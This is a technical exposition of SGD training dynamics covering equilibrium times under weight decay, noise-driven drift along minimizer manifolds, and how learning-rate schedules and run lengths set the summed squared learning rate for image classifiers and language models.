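Li, Lyu and Arora conjectured that training with a constant learning rate η and weight decay λ takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to reach equilibrium. If two groups of networks start from different distributions of weights and train with the same settings, then after that many steps the distribution of outputs on any given input should be nearly the same in both groups. Individual networks keep changing, but this distribution should stay about the same as training continues.

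In a stronger form of the conjecture, the two groups also stay alike if they then go through the same further training, such as a final cut in the learning rate. Staying longer at equilibrium would therefore not improve the final network. The conjecture excludes pathological starts, such as a network whose units are all dead. The time to reach equilibrium gains a logarithmic factor if the initial weights or learning rate are extremely large or small.

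With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a batch size of 128 gives about 391 steps per epoch, and 20,000 steps take about 51 epochs. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by ten, which reduces this to roughly 2,000 steps, or five epochs. Cutting η to 0.001 makes the time a hundred times longer, with or without momentum.

The most direct test used a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Li, Lyu and Arora trained 500 copies under each of three schedules that had the same ηλ from epoch 81. The average errors coincided from then on, including after a final phase with a lower learning rate and no weight decay. The distributions of predicted classes on the test images were also close, and the gap between them shrank as the number of copies grew. But ηλ was 0.01 in the shared phase, so 1/(ηλ) was only 100 steps.

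They trained the ResNet on CIFAR-10 under five different schedules for 500 epochs, then gave all five runs the same settings. The runs converged to similar accuracy and weight norm, and each reached about 95% test accuracy after a final learning-rate cut. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal output distributions, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

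They also tested how the recovery time scales with 1/(ηλ). After another network, VGG16, had reached equilibrium, they divided η by ten and multiplied λ by ten. This leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the effective learning rate a factor of ten away from its equilibrium value. The recovery time was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ).

### Why 1/η² gives a different number

At η = 0.1, 1/η² is 100 steps, a quarter of an epoch, while 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps. The smaller number leaves out the noise level and applies only if the weights keep their length. In a normalized network, the drift of the direction depends on the sum of the squared effective learning rates, (η/|w|²)². The table shows this sum for weights that start at length 1 with σ = 1, using a formula from *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022). The second column gives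 the sum if the length stayed at 1.

| Steps at η = 0.1 | Length fixed at 1 | Normalized, no weight decay | Normalized, λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 102 |

For about the first 100 steps, the direction drifts at about the speed that 1/η² implies. The noise then lengthens the weight vector, which slows the drift. Without weight decay, the length keeps growing and the sum rises only logarithmically. With weight decay, the length levels off after about 5,000 steps, and the sum then rises by 1 every 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 10,000 here.

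At a fixed length, the weights take on the order of 1/η² steps to move noticeably. Once the length of a normalized network's weights has settled, the network keeps moving on a time scale of 1/(ηλ) steps. Li, Wang and Yu proved that, when η and λ shrink together in a fixed ratio, normalized networks follow the same path with and without weight decay, but exponentially more slowly without it. In the example, matching 20,000 steps with weight decay takes about 270,000 steps without it, and matching 40,000 takes about 15 million.

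### Proofs of the conjecture

Li, Wang and Arora's theorem about the 1/η² drift doesn't apply directly to normalized networks trained with weight decay. A scale-invariant loss with weight decay has no minimizer, because shrinking the weights always lowers the penalty without changing the rest of the loss, so there is no manifold of minimizers to drift along.

Li, Wang and Yu got around this by multiplying the weights by (λ/η)^(1/4), which keeps their settled length at a constant size as η and λ change. In these units, the update becomes ordinary SGD with learning rate √(ηλ) and a weak pull toward the origin. The earlier theory then applies, and a drift time of one over the squared learning rate becomes 1/(ηλ). Starting weights of ordinary length don't fit these units, so the proof uses a rescaling that changes during the run. It gives a time of

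ln((2λ/η)(e^(2T) − 1) + 1) / (4ηλ)

steps, where T is the time on the clock of the slow SDE. As T grows, the distribution of weight directions approaches a single equilibrium for any start near the manifold. The main conditions are

- a smooth, scale-invariant loss for each training example;
- minimizers that form one connected manifold, with a Hessian of the same rank everywhere;
- noise that can push the direction of the weights every way along the manifold;
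- ηλ close to zero, with η at most a fixed multiple of λ.

Label noise alone doesn't meet the noise condition because it pushes only across the valley, and minibatch noise doesn't meet it where the network fits every example exactly. The training set may also be too small. In the theorem, each training example contributes one noise vector, so 50,000 images supply at most 50,000 independent directions, but the manifold of a large classifier can have millions of dimensions. Data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and batch normalization supply more directions. An equilibrium might also exist with fewer directions than the manifold has dimensions, since the noise directions change from place to place, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

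The fixed multiple in the last condition can be any constant, but the theorem doesn't specify how small ηλ must then be. In the worked example, η is 200 times λ. The value of T needed to reach equilibrium is also unknown. For large T, the number of steps in the formula grows by 1/(2ηλ) for each extra unit of T, so a network that reaches equilibrium at T = 10 would need several times 1/(ηλ) steps.

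Li, Wang and Yu checked the formula on a normalized linear model with ten weights and eight training examples, whose solutions of length 1 form a circle. They ran 60 copies of the model for each combination of learning rate η and number of steps, with η between 0.0001 and 0.01 and λ = 0.05. The copies spread around the circle as predicted, and the formula, which includes a logarithm, fitted better than a time proportional to 1/(ηλ).

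### ResNets that keep improving

Li, Lyu and Arora trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 to test whether a small learning rate can do as well as a large one. They used momentum of 0.9 and an initial weight decay of 0.0005. The usual learning rate for this setup starts at 0.1, but they started at 0.001, held it for 5,000 epochs and then divided it by ten. (The caption of a companion plot gives 0.01, but both captions describe two tenfold cuts from 0.1 at epoch 0, which yields 0.001.) This run matched the test accuracy of the standard schedule. Li, Wang and Yu describe the network's test accuracy as still improving after thousands of epochs at nearly 100% training accuracy.

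At a batch size of 128, 5,000 epochs are about two million steps, which is one unit of 1/(ηλ), or about ten after correcting for momentum. The length of the run is therefore roughly consistent with the conjecture. Some noise also remains at "nearly full" accuracy. Li, Lyu and Arora used data augmentation in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, so the network rarely trained on exactly the same image twice.

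An experiment by Li, Wang and Yu fits the conjecture less easily. They trained a 32-layer ResNet at η = 0.8 and λ = 0.0005 without cutting the learning rate. Training accuracy, test accuracy and weight length all levelled off within 100 epochs. At various points they took the current network, cut its learning rate to 0.001 and trained it for 1,000 more epochs. Final test accuracy was higher the later they made the cut, even long after those three measures had levelled off.

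Here 1/(ηλ) is 2,500 steps, about six epochs at a batch size of 128, so the network was still changing in a way that mattered after more than 15 times that long. The unknown constant in the conjecture must be large for this network. A steady weight length, which Li, Lyu and Arora proposed as a good sign of equilibrium, can therefore appear long before equilibrium. Li, Wang and Yu suggest estimating T from a run with a larger learning rate and using it to decide when to cut the rate in a slower run, but they did not test this.

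### What the network forgets

Under the original conjecture, the starting point stops mattering altogether, but Li, Lyu and Arora found evidence that the weights still depend on it. Averaging the weights from two epochs of the same run improved test accuracy by about 2%, while earlier work had found no gain from averaging runs with different initial weights. Each run evidently stays in its own region of the loss surface. The conjecture can still hold for the network's outputs if these regions are equivalent. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function the network computes.

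*Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proved a more limited version. Training first descends into a basin in about 1/√(ηλ) steps. It then reaches a temporary equilibrium inside that basin in about 1/(ηλ) steps, and crosses into other basins only after a time exponential in a power of 1/(ηλ). The temporary equilibrium depends on the basin where the run began. The proof assumes isolated minima and equal noise in all directions, which are both unrealistic for large networks.

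Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, removed both assumptions and the requirement that all minimizers form one connected manifold. For nearly all starting directions, the distribution settles within the starting basin and stays there for at least e^(c/√(ηλ)) steps, where c is an unknown constant. In the worked example, 1/√(ηλ) is about 141. If c were 1, the run would stay for at least about 10⁶¹ steps, but if c were 0.1, it might leave after about 1.4 million, which a long run can reach. The proof still requires the demanding noise condition and an η that is at most a constant multiple of λ.

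Li, Wang and Wang trained a network of 1,786 weights on 1,280 MNIST images, running 15 copies from each of two random starting points. Each run lasted 800,000 steps, with η and λ both 1/32, so 1/(ηλ) was about 1,000 steps. The distances between the weights of copies from the same start levelled off at similar values in the two groups, while the distances between the groups levelled off at a much larger value. Results were similar for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images. The weights therefore still depended on their starting point after hundreds of times 1/(ηλ). Because the experiment compared weights rather than outputs, it doesn't show whether the two groups had learned different functions or the same ones with the hidden units arranged differently.

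## Learning-rate schedules and early stopping

The drift times of 1/η² and 1/(ηλ) steps assume a constant learning rate. Most runs lower the rate as they go, and in a network without normalization layers the drift slows with the square of the rate. Each step after arrival moves the weights along the minimizer manifold in proportion to its own η², so the total drift depends on the summed squared learning rate:

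S = sum of η² over the steps after arrival

At a constant rate, S is η² times the number of steps.

### Why the squares add up

In the valley with curvature κ(s), the average push per step is −¼η²cκ′, where c is set by the label noise. This formula assumes that the fluctuations across the valley have reached their steady variance, ηc/2, which takes about 1/(ηκ) steps. If η changes little within that settling time, the variance stays close to ηc/2 and the formula holds at every step. Halfway through a cosine schedule of 100,000 steps that starts at 0.1, with κ = 1, the rate changes by only about 0.06% within one settling time. The condition fails near the end, where the rate approaches zero, but the last tenth of a cosine schedule supplies only about 0.003% of its S.

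A sudden cut in the learning rate briefly breaks the condition. At first the weights still fluctuate as widely as before, so they drift faster than they normally would at the new rate until the fluctuations shrink. The total extra movement is κ′c(η − η′)/(8κ), where η′ is the rate after the cut. This is of order η, so it is negligible compared with a completed drift.

Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for changing learning rates in their comparison of SGD with and without momentum. They write the rate at step k as η × λ(kη²), where the function λ describes the shape of the schedule and stays fixed as η shrinks. The weights then follow a slow SDE in which λ² multiplies the push along the floor and λ multiplies the random kicks. The theorem requires the changes in the rate over the run to add up to at most a fixed multiple of η. Cosine decay, linear decay and any fixed number of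 sudden cuts all qualify.

This extends the theorem of Li, Wang and Arora, which covers a constant learning rate. Because the variance of the random kicks also grows with λ², S is the time variable for both parts of the SDE. A schedule therefore determines how far the weights get along their path but doesn't change the path itself (or, with random kicks, the distribution of paths). Neither the original theorem nor the extension gives an error estimate for a particular run.

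S measures drift only while the noise variance stays constant. If the noise shrinks as the loss falls, as minibatch noise does near an exact fit, each η² has to be multiplied by the noise variance at that step, so late steps contribute even less.

### The same run under different schedules

In the two-weight network with label 0, a label error of size δ shrinks the weight u to a fraction exp(−δ²S/2) of its value on arrival at the valley floor, where S is the sum of η² over the steps after arrival. Only this sum matters because, by the exact identity for that network, each step multiplies u² − v² by about 1 − η²δ², and the order of the factors doesn't change their product. The table uses a peak rate of η = 0.1, a label error of δ = 0.1 and a run of 100,000 steps. The last two columns assume the run reaches the valley floor after a third of its steps, just after the last schedule's first cut.

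| Schedule | S, arrival at the start | Share of u left | S, arrival after one third | Share of u left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 | 0.7% | 667 | 3.6% |
| Constant for 90% of the run, then linear to zero | 933 | 0.9% | 600 | 5% |
| Cosine to zero | 375 | 15% | 95 | 62% |
| Linear to zero | 333 | 19% | 99 | 61% |
| Tenfold cuts at one third and two thirds | 337 | 19% | 3.4 | 98% |

The two smallest percentages are below 2.2%, where the formula stops working, so they mean only that the drift is essentially over.

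For any peak rate and run length, cosine decay gives 3/8 of the constant-rate S, because the average of ((1 + cos x)/2)² over the schedule is ¼ × (1 + ½). Linear decay gives 1/3, the average of x² between 0 and 1. A cosine run therefore needs 8/3 times as many steps as a constant-rate run with the same peak rate to drift equally far. Doubling the peak rate quadruples S, while doubling the number of steps only doubles it.

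Late arrival reduces drift far more under a decaying schedule than under a constant one. With cosine decay, a run that arrives halfway through has only 7.6% of the schedule's S left, and u keeps 87% of its value. With step cuts, almost all of S comes before the first cut, so a run that arrives just after that cut hardly drifts, although two thirds of its steps remain.

In normalized networks with weight decay, the drift per step is proportional to ηλ once the length of the weights has settled, so it falls with η instead of η². Right after a tenfold cut in η, though, the weights are still as long as before and the drift is a hundred times slower. As weight decay shortens the weights, the drift recovers to a tenth of its old speed. This takes about 1/(4ηλ) steps, or 50,000 at η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005 without momentum. Many runs end before then, so a cut affects them much as it would a network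 without normalization.

### Schedules whose drift never finishes

If the learning rate falls as 1/k, where k is the step number, the sum of its squares, S, is finite. For example, a rate of 0.1 × 1,000/(k + 1,000) starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 after 1,000 steps, and S approaches 10 without exceeding it. In the two-weight network with δ = 0.1, u then keeps at least 95% of its value however long the run continues.

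A rate that falls as 1/√k is a borderline case, because S then grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. If the rate again starts at 0.1 and begins to decay after about 1,000 steps, S reaches 46 after 100,000 steps, and u is still at 79% of its initial value. One time constant of the drift needs S = 200, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps on this schedule, compared with 20,000 at a constant rate of 0.1.

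The 1/k schedule is a classic choice in optimization theory. Convergence proofs for SGD usually require the sum of the learning rates to be infinite, so that the weights can reach a distant minimum, and the sum of the squared learning rates to be finite, so that the noise dies away. *Analysis of Kinetic Models for Label Switching and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) imposes the continuous-time form of both conditions for a loss with a single minimizer, where the weights have nowhere to drift and a finite sum of squares does no harm. On a manifold of minimizers, a finite sum of squares stops the drift at a point that depends on where the run reached the manifold.

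### What lowering the rate gains

Lowering the rate reduces the shaking across the valley. In a direction of curvature κ, the shaking adds ½κ × ηc/2 to the loss on average. This sums over all directions to ¼ηc times the trace of the Hessian. For a network with a trace of 1,000 and c = 0.01, the extra loss is 0.25 at η = 0.1 and 0.025 at η = 0.01. Wang and colleagues likewise note that the loss levels off at a value proportional to η times the noise variance, and that practitioners then lower the rate to get below it. *A Continuous-time Stochastic Gradient Descent Method for Continuous Data* (2021) notes that SGD usually doesn't converge to the minimizer with a constant rate, but can if the rate decreases.

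A tenfold cut in the learning rate therefore removes 90% of the extra loss but 99% of the drift's speed. One run can have both the high rate's faster drift and the low rate's smaller loss if the cut comes late enough. At η = 0.01, shaking in a direction with κ = 1 dies down within a few hundred steps, so the low-rate phase can be short. Shaking takes much longer to die down in directions with little curvature, but each of these adds little to the loss.

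HaoChen and colleagues proved their recovery result with a three-phase schedule of this kind. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, δ²S is 1 in each of the first two phases and ε² in the last, where ε is the allowed final error. The last phase therefore adds almost no drift, even though it can be by far the longest.

Noise-driven drift isn't the only argument for holding the learning rate high. Wen and colleagues picture the loss landscape of language models as a sloping river valley, where a large rate carries the weights downstream faster but also makes them bounce between the hillsides. The final decay stops the bouncing, and the progress already made shows up in the loss. Movement down a slope is proportional to η, so the sum of the learning rates measures it. Cosine decay keeps half of that sum, compared with 3/8 of S. A schedule with a long constant phase keeps more of both than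 cosine decay does, so its success in practice can't show which kind of movement is responsible.

### Cutting the rate at different times

In the most direct experiment, Ren, Ma and Ying (2024, *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*) trained VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with SGD at η = 0.1 and a batch size of 128. From epoch 200 onwards, they branched off runs at many points and trained each for another 1,000 epochs at a lower learning rate, η = 0.01.

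The timing of the learning-rate cut made little difference to the branches' training loss, especially once the main run's training loss had levelled off at around epoch 500. But later cuts led to lower final test loss, so the main run was still changing in a useful way after its training loss had stopped improving.

The branches couldn't catch up because S grows too slowly at the lower rate. An epoch has about 391 steps, so each epoch at η = 0.1 adds 3.9 to S. A branch of 1,000 epochs at η = 0.01 adds 39, as much as ten epochs at the higher rate. Delaying the cut by 100 epochs adds ten times as much drift as the entire low-rate phase.

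Ren and colleagues also plotted the weights along the two directions in which they varied most. The training loss formed an open valley of near-zero loss, while the test loss had an isolated minimum. The high-rate run moved through the valley towards that minimum. The two directions account for 78% of the variance in the weights, but this is weak evidence of a directed path. A pure random walk in many dimensions would put about 76% of its variance in its first two directions, because the shares fall in the ratio 1 to ¼ to ⅑ and so on. The steady fall in the final test loss is better evidence of direction.

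To explain the pattern, they analysed a model that predicts |w|^γ (w·x) from an input x, where γ stands for the network's depth. With label noise, the weights drift towards the solution with the smallest length, except at γ = 0, where the model is ordinary linear regression and has no such drift. For γ above ½, the number of steps needed to get close to that solution is proportional to 1/(η²σ²) times a factor that depends on the data, where η is the learning rate and σ is the size of the label error. After the learning-rate cut, the weights drop quickly to a nearby point on the manifold, so the timing of the cut determines where the run ends.

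The experiment is limited evidence for this mechanism because it used ordinary minibatch noise, while the analysis of the drift assumes label noise. It also measured test loss rather than sharpness, and it covered one network on one dataset. The ResNet experiment of Li, Wang and Yu in the previous section had the same design and the same outcome.

### Early stopping

To avoid overfitting and save computation, many practitioners set aside some data as a validation set and stop training when the loss on it has not improved for a chosen number of steps, called the patience. This rule can end a run at two points that leave little or no time for drift.

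Early stopping can end a run before it reaches the minimizer manifold. If some training labels are wrong, a network often learns the general pattern first and the wrong labels later, so the validation loss can rise while the training loss is still falling. With cross-entropy, the validation loss can also rise because the network becomes too confident in its mistakes, even while its accuracy improves. A run that stops this early has an S of zero, and the theory of drift doesn't apply to it.

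Early stopping can also end the run soon after arrival, because the improvement within one patience window may be too small to detect. With δ = 0.1 and a patience of 5,000 steps, u in the two-weight network falls by 22% at η = 0.1 but by only 0.25% at η = 0.01. If validation loss improved at a similar pace, random fluctuations could easily hide the 0.25% improvement.

Early stopping lets a run continue while its validation loss steadily improves. In the matrix-recovery experiment of Blanc and colleagues, for example, a rule with enough patience would have let the drift continue. But in the experiment of Ren and colleagues, movement through the valley was only loosely related to the test loss while the learning rate stayed high, and the benefit appeared after the rate was cut. A rule based on the validation loss at the high rate could stop such a run while it was still making progress. Measuring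 the validation loss after a short trial decay from the current weights would give a better signal but require extra computation.

Some schedules use the same signal to cut the learning rate instead of stopping. If the validation loss levels off at arrival and the rate then falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the next 100,000 steps add only 10 to S. In the two-weight network, u keeps 95% of its value over those steps, so the cut limits the drift nearly as much as stopping would.

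### Sharpness in language models when the rate falls

S describes how far weights move towards flatter solutions. Lowering the learning rate should slow that movement without reversing it, but measurements on language models show a reversal.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured sharpness in saved checkpoints from the pretraining of five language models. Computing the Hessian of a large model takes too much computation, so they estimated sharpness by adding small Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They checked this proxy against the true sharpness on a model with 14 million weights.

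Sharpness rose during training. In two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for a long period and then decayed. Their sharpness stayed flat until the decay began, then rose steeply. Rofin and colleagues attribute the rise to the stability limit, since a lower learning rate allows greater sharpness before training becomes unstable. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

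Label-noise drift can't produce this rise in sharpness, because it always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, whatever the learning rate. The rise more likely comes from the ordinary gradient, which keeps lowering the loss and moves the weights into sharper regions that the higher rate had kept them out of. It is less clear why sharpness stayed constant before the decay. Drift towards flatter solutions may have been too slow to see, or it may have balanced the sharpening that comes with a falling loss.

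The length of the decay phase also matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They held the learning rate constant, then lowered it to 10% of its peak over a final phase of varying length. They then fine-tuned each model on computer code and measured forgetting, the rise in loss on the original kind of text.

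Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss. The shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one. Shorter decays also made the models less sensitive to Gaussian noise in the weights. For small noise, the average rise in loss is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so the lower sensitivity is indirect evidence that shorter decays left flatter solutions.

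The difference in S is probably too small to explain the difference in flatness. If the decay is linear, the 5% schedule keeps 97% of the constant-rate S and the 20% schedule keeps 87%. Having 11% more S would hardly make a run flatter if it had already drifted for the whole constant phase. More plausibly, the longer decay gave the weights more time at low learning rates to move into sharper regions.

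Watts and colleagues also varied the peak learning rate. Higher peaks lowered the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, and they reduced forgetting even where they made the pretraining loss worse. The largest rate, 0.003, was ten times the rate that gave the best pretraining loss, which makes S 100 times larger. The results fit faster drift and a lower stability limit equally well.

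Their comparison of token budgets is evidence against drift as the main influence. At a given peak learning rate and batch size, training on more tokens means more steps and a larger S, which should lead to flatter solutions. Instead, the measured curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with the number of tokens. This is the curvature in one direction rather than the trace, so the solutions may still have become flatter in other directions.

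A short phase at the end of training can change sharpness more than a long drift seems to. Watts and colleagues continued training OLMo-2-1B, a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more with Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which directly favours flat solutions by computing each gradient at weights shifted slightly in the direction that increases the loss. Compared with the standard optimizer over the same extra tokens, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, while the average benchmark score before fine-tuning was almost the same (42.9 against 43.2). It didn't reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music data. Much of the final sharpness evidently depended on the extra phase, which was little more than 1% of the original training.

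## How many steps real training runs have

We can compute S, the sum of η² over a training run's steps, from the run's published settings. S is billions of times larger for a standard image classifier than for a typical fine-tuned language model. The other factors that set the speed of the drift are uncertain by several powers of ten, so this gap doesn't prove that drift finishes in the image classifier and hardly starts in the language model. Many large runs also never reach a minimizer manifold.

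### Steps and learning rates of four kinds of run

The standard recipe for training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced these networks. It uses SGD with momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. Training stops after 64,000 steps, or about 164 epochs. The first phase contributes 32,000 × 0.1² = 320 to S, and the second and third add 1.6 and 0.016.

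The classic recipe for ResNet-50 on ImageNet trains for 90 epochs with batches of 256 images, at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for 30 epochs each. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so this takes about 450,000 steps.

*Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes the pretraining of a language model with 3 billion weights. The optimizer is AdamW, and the learning rate rises to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps and stays there. The batch size doubles twice, from 4.2 million tokens per step to 16.8 million, so the run gets through 930 billion tokens in 128,000 steps. A longer version of the run, on 4 trillion tokens, takes 310,000 steps.

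Fine-tuning runs are much shorter. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a run of about 1,104 AdamW steps on a cosine schedule with a peak learning rate of 0.00002. That model has only 42 million weights, but *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) uses the same peak rate to fine-tune the much larger Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, for three epochs.

The table also includes two less usual runs. In *On residual network depth* (2025), a CIFAR-10 ResNet trains at a constant learning rate of 0.3 for 100,000 steps. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), small language models train from the start at the typical fine-tuning rate of 0.00002, but for a million steps.

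| Run | Optimizer | Steps | Peak η | Schedule | S | S with momentum counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, standard | SGD, β = 0.9 | 64,000 | 0.1 | Tenfold cuts at 32,000 and 48,000 | 322 | 32,200 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, constant rate | SGD, β = 0.9 | 100,000 | 0.3 | Constant | 9,000 | 900,000 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, 90 epochs | SGD, β = 0.9 | 450,000 | 0.1 | Tenfold cuts at 150,000 and 300,000 | 1,515 | 151,500 |
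| Pretraining, 930 billion tokens | AdamW | 128,000 | 0.0003 | Warm-up, then constant | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Pretraining, 4 trillion tokens | AdamW | 310,000 | 0.0003 | Warm-up, then constant | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Pretraining at a fine-tuning rate | AdamW | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | Warm-up, then constant | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Fine-tuning, 42 million weights | AdamW | 1,104 | 0.00002 | Warm-up, then cosine | 0.00000017 | 0.00000017 |
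| Fine-tuning, round numbers | AdamW | 3,000 | 0.00002 | Constant | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |

Momentum of 0.9 multiplies S by a hundred for SGD and leaves the AdamW rows unchanged.

The number of steps is a poor predictor of S. The million-step run has about eight times as many steps as the 930-billion-token run, but its S is almost 30 times smaller. The 930-billion-token run accumulates that much S in its first 6,000 steps.

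These values are also upper limits, because only the steps after a run gets close to the manifold count. If the standard CIFAR-10 run gets there just after its first learning-rate cut, the remaining S is 1.6 instead of 322. A run at a constant learning rate of 0.3 that got there at the same step would still have an S of about 6,100 remaining. It would therefore allow almost 4,000 times as much drift, although neither run is unusually long.

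### What S leaves out

With SGD and label noise, the amount of drift depends on S, on the variance of the noise and on how quickly sharpness changes along the manifold.

Whether the drift finishes during a run of the ImageNet recipe depends on the size of the noise. Suppose the two-weight network with label 0 were trained under this recipe, with label errors of size δ averaged over batches of 256. The run would last δ²S/(2 × 256) time constants of the drift, where S is 151,500 with momentum counted. For δ = 1 that is about 300 time constants, so the drift would finish early in the run. For δ = 0.01 it is 0.03, so the weights would barely move.

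Both values are plausible for a real classifier. With the cross-entropy loss, the error is close to 1 for an image that the network confidently misclassifies and 0.01 for one it classifies correctly with 99% confidence. Because the variance depends on the squared error, a few difficult images can cause most of the noise. If 1% of the images have an error of 1 and the rest have an error of 0.01, the average squared error is about 0.01, and the run lasts three time constants.

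The effect of sharpness is just as large. If the single training input of the two-weight network is 10 instead of 1, the curvature across the valley becomes 100u² instead of u² and changes 100 times as fast along the floor, so the drift is 100 times faster, provided training remains stable. With an input of 0.1, the drift is 100 times slower.

Adam's learning rate isn't comparable with SGD's, because Adam moves each weight by about η per step whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradients are mostly noise and nothing pulls a weight back, after k steps it will be about η√k = √S from where it started. Under Adam, S is therefore a squared distance, which means little unless compared with the size of the weights.

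In the two-weight network whose solutions satisfy uv = 1, Adam's drift has a time constant of 2/η² steps, but this assumes weights of about 1. Language models usually start with weights of about 0.02. Shrinking all the weights by a factor w has the same effect on Adam as raising the learning rate by 1/w, because Adam ignores the scale of the gradient. The time constant therefore becomes 2w²/η² steps. For w = 0.02 it is 2,500 times shorter. (The label error must be small enough to keep the weights near the floor. At η = 0.0003 and w = 0.02, that means well below 0.1.)

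| Run with AdamW | √S | Time constants, weights of size 1 | Time constants, weights of size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 128,000 steps | 0.11 | 0.006 | 14 |
| Pretraining, 310,000 steps | 0.17 | 0.014 | 35 |
| One million steps at 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 3,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.0000006 | 0.0015 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,104 steps | 0.0004 | 0.00000008 | 0.0002 |

For pretraining, this one assumption determines whether the drift has hardly begun or finished long ago. The conclusion for ordinary fine-tuning is more robust. Even with weights of 0.02, the 3,000-step run completes about 0.15% of a time constant. In the 1,104-step run, a steady gradient could move a weight by up to about 0.011, the sum of the learning rates, while noise alone would move it by about 0.0004. Fine-tuning can change a model a great deal, but almost all of that change comes from the ordinary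 gradient.

The pretraining estimates also assume that noise dominates every gradient, which may not hold with batches of millions of tokens. If noise supplies only a tenth of the squared gradient that Adam tracks, the drift is about ten times slower, and the estimate of 14 time constants falls to 1.4. Larger batches make such a small noise share more likely, so batch size matters even though Adam cancels the noise level when noise dominates.

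The two ResNet recipes use normalization layers and weight decay, so 1/(ηλ) steps is a more natural unit for them than S. At the usual λ = 0.0001, and counting momentum, the CIFAR-10 recipe lasts about 3.4 of these units and the ImageNet recipe about 17, almost all of them before the first learning rate cut. The ResNet of Li, Wang and Yu was still changing after more than 15 units, so neither recipe is certain to run long enough for the drift to finish.

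### Whether real runs reach a minimizer manifold

The theory of drift applies only when the weights are close to a surface of solutions with equal loss. A rough test is whether the network has more weights than numbers to match, since it needs more to fit them exactly and still have free dimensions. The table counts one number per class for each image and one per token for text.

| Run | Weights | Numbers to match | Numbers per weight |
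|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 0.5 million | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 0.5 million | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-1202 | 19.4 million | 0.5 million | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | about 25 million | 1.28 billion | about 50 |
| Pretraining, 930 billion tokens | 3 billion | 930 billion | 310 |

The larger CIFAR-10 networks come closest to the theory. With the standard recipe, the 1,202-layer network reaches a training error below 0.1%. But the recipe randomly shifts each image by up to four pixels and may flip it, which creates up to 162 versions of every image. Fitting them all exactly would mean matching 81 million numbers, though many of these are nearly redundant because the versions look so alike. The cross-entropy loss doesn't reach zero either. So at the end of the run, the weights are near something like a manifold of solutions, but some noise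 remains.

ImageNet training with ResNet-50 usually ends with the training loss well above zero. The network has about 50 numbers to match per weight, so we shouldn't expect an exact fit. A whole surface of weight settings may still share the lowest reachable loss, but the only directions certain to be flat are symmetries of the network, and drift along them doesn't change its predictions. Other directions may be almost flat, and there the slope of the loss competes with the noise.

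Language-model pretraining is even further from an exact fit, and most of the data appear only once. The pretraining runs in *Demystifying Data Organization* last a single epoch. The Allen Institute for AI's announcement of its open model, *OLMo 2 32B*, gives 1.5 epochs and up to 6 trillion tokens. A model trained for a single epoch never returns to a token, so it has no fixed set of examples to fit.

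One exception is *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which studies models of up to 1.5 billion weights that train repeatedly on pools of 0.333, 1 or 3 billion tokens. The weights can outnumber the tokens, so an exact fit is conceivable. But these runs use weight decay, which pulls the weights away from any exact fit. The decay values range from 0.011 to 3.0, and because AdamW applies the decay at every step, its total effect depends on the batch size. Over the grid of learning rates η and weight decays λ, 1/(ηλ) ranges from about 80 to 180,000 steps.

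Fine-tuning, unlike pretraining, is likely to have a manifold of solutions, because a model with billions of weights could probably fit a fine-tuning set of a few million tokens exactly. But three epochs at a low learning rate often end before the model reaches that manifold. S after arrival would then be zero, so even the tiny values in the table would be too high.

### The river valley in place of the manifold

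Wen and colleagues' river valley, whose floor slopes downhill, is the main candidate to replace the manifold as a picture of pretraining. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the direction of lowest curvature. The loss rises steeply in every other direction. In their simplest example, the loss is ½γx₁² − x₂, so the curvature across the valley is γ everywhere and the loss falls steadily as x₂ grows. The sum of the learning rates measures progress down such a slope, and it is about 38 for the 128,000-step pretraining run.

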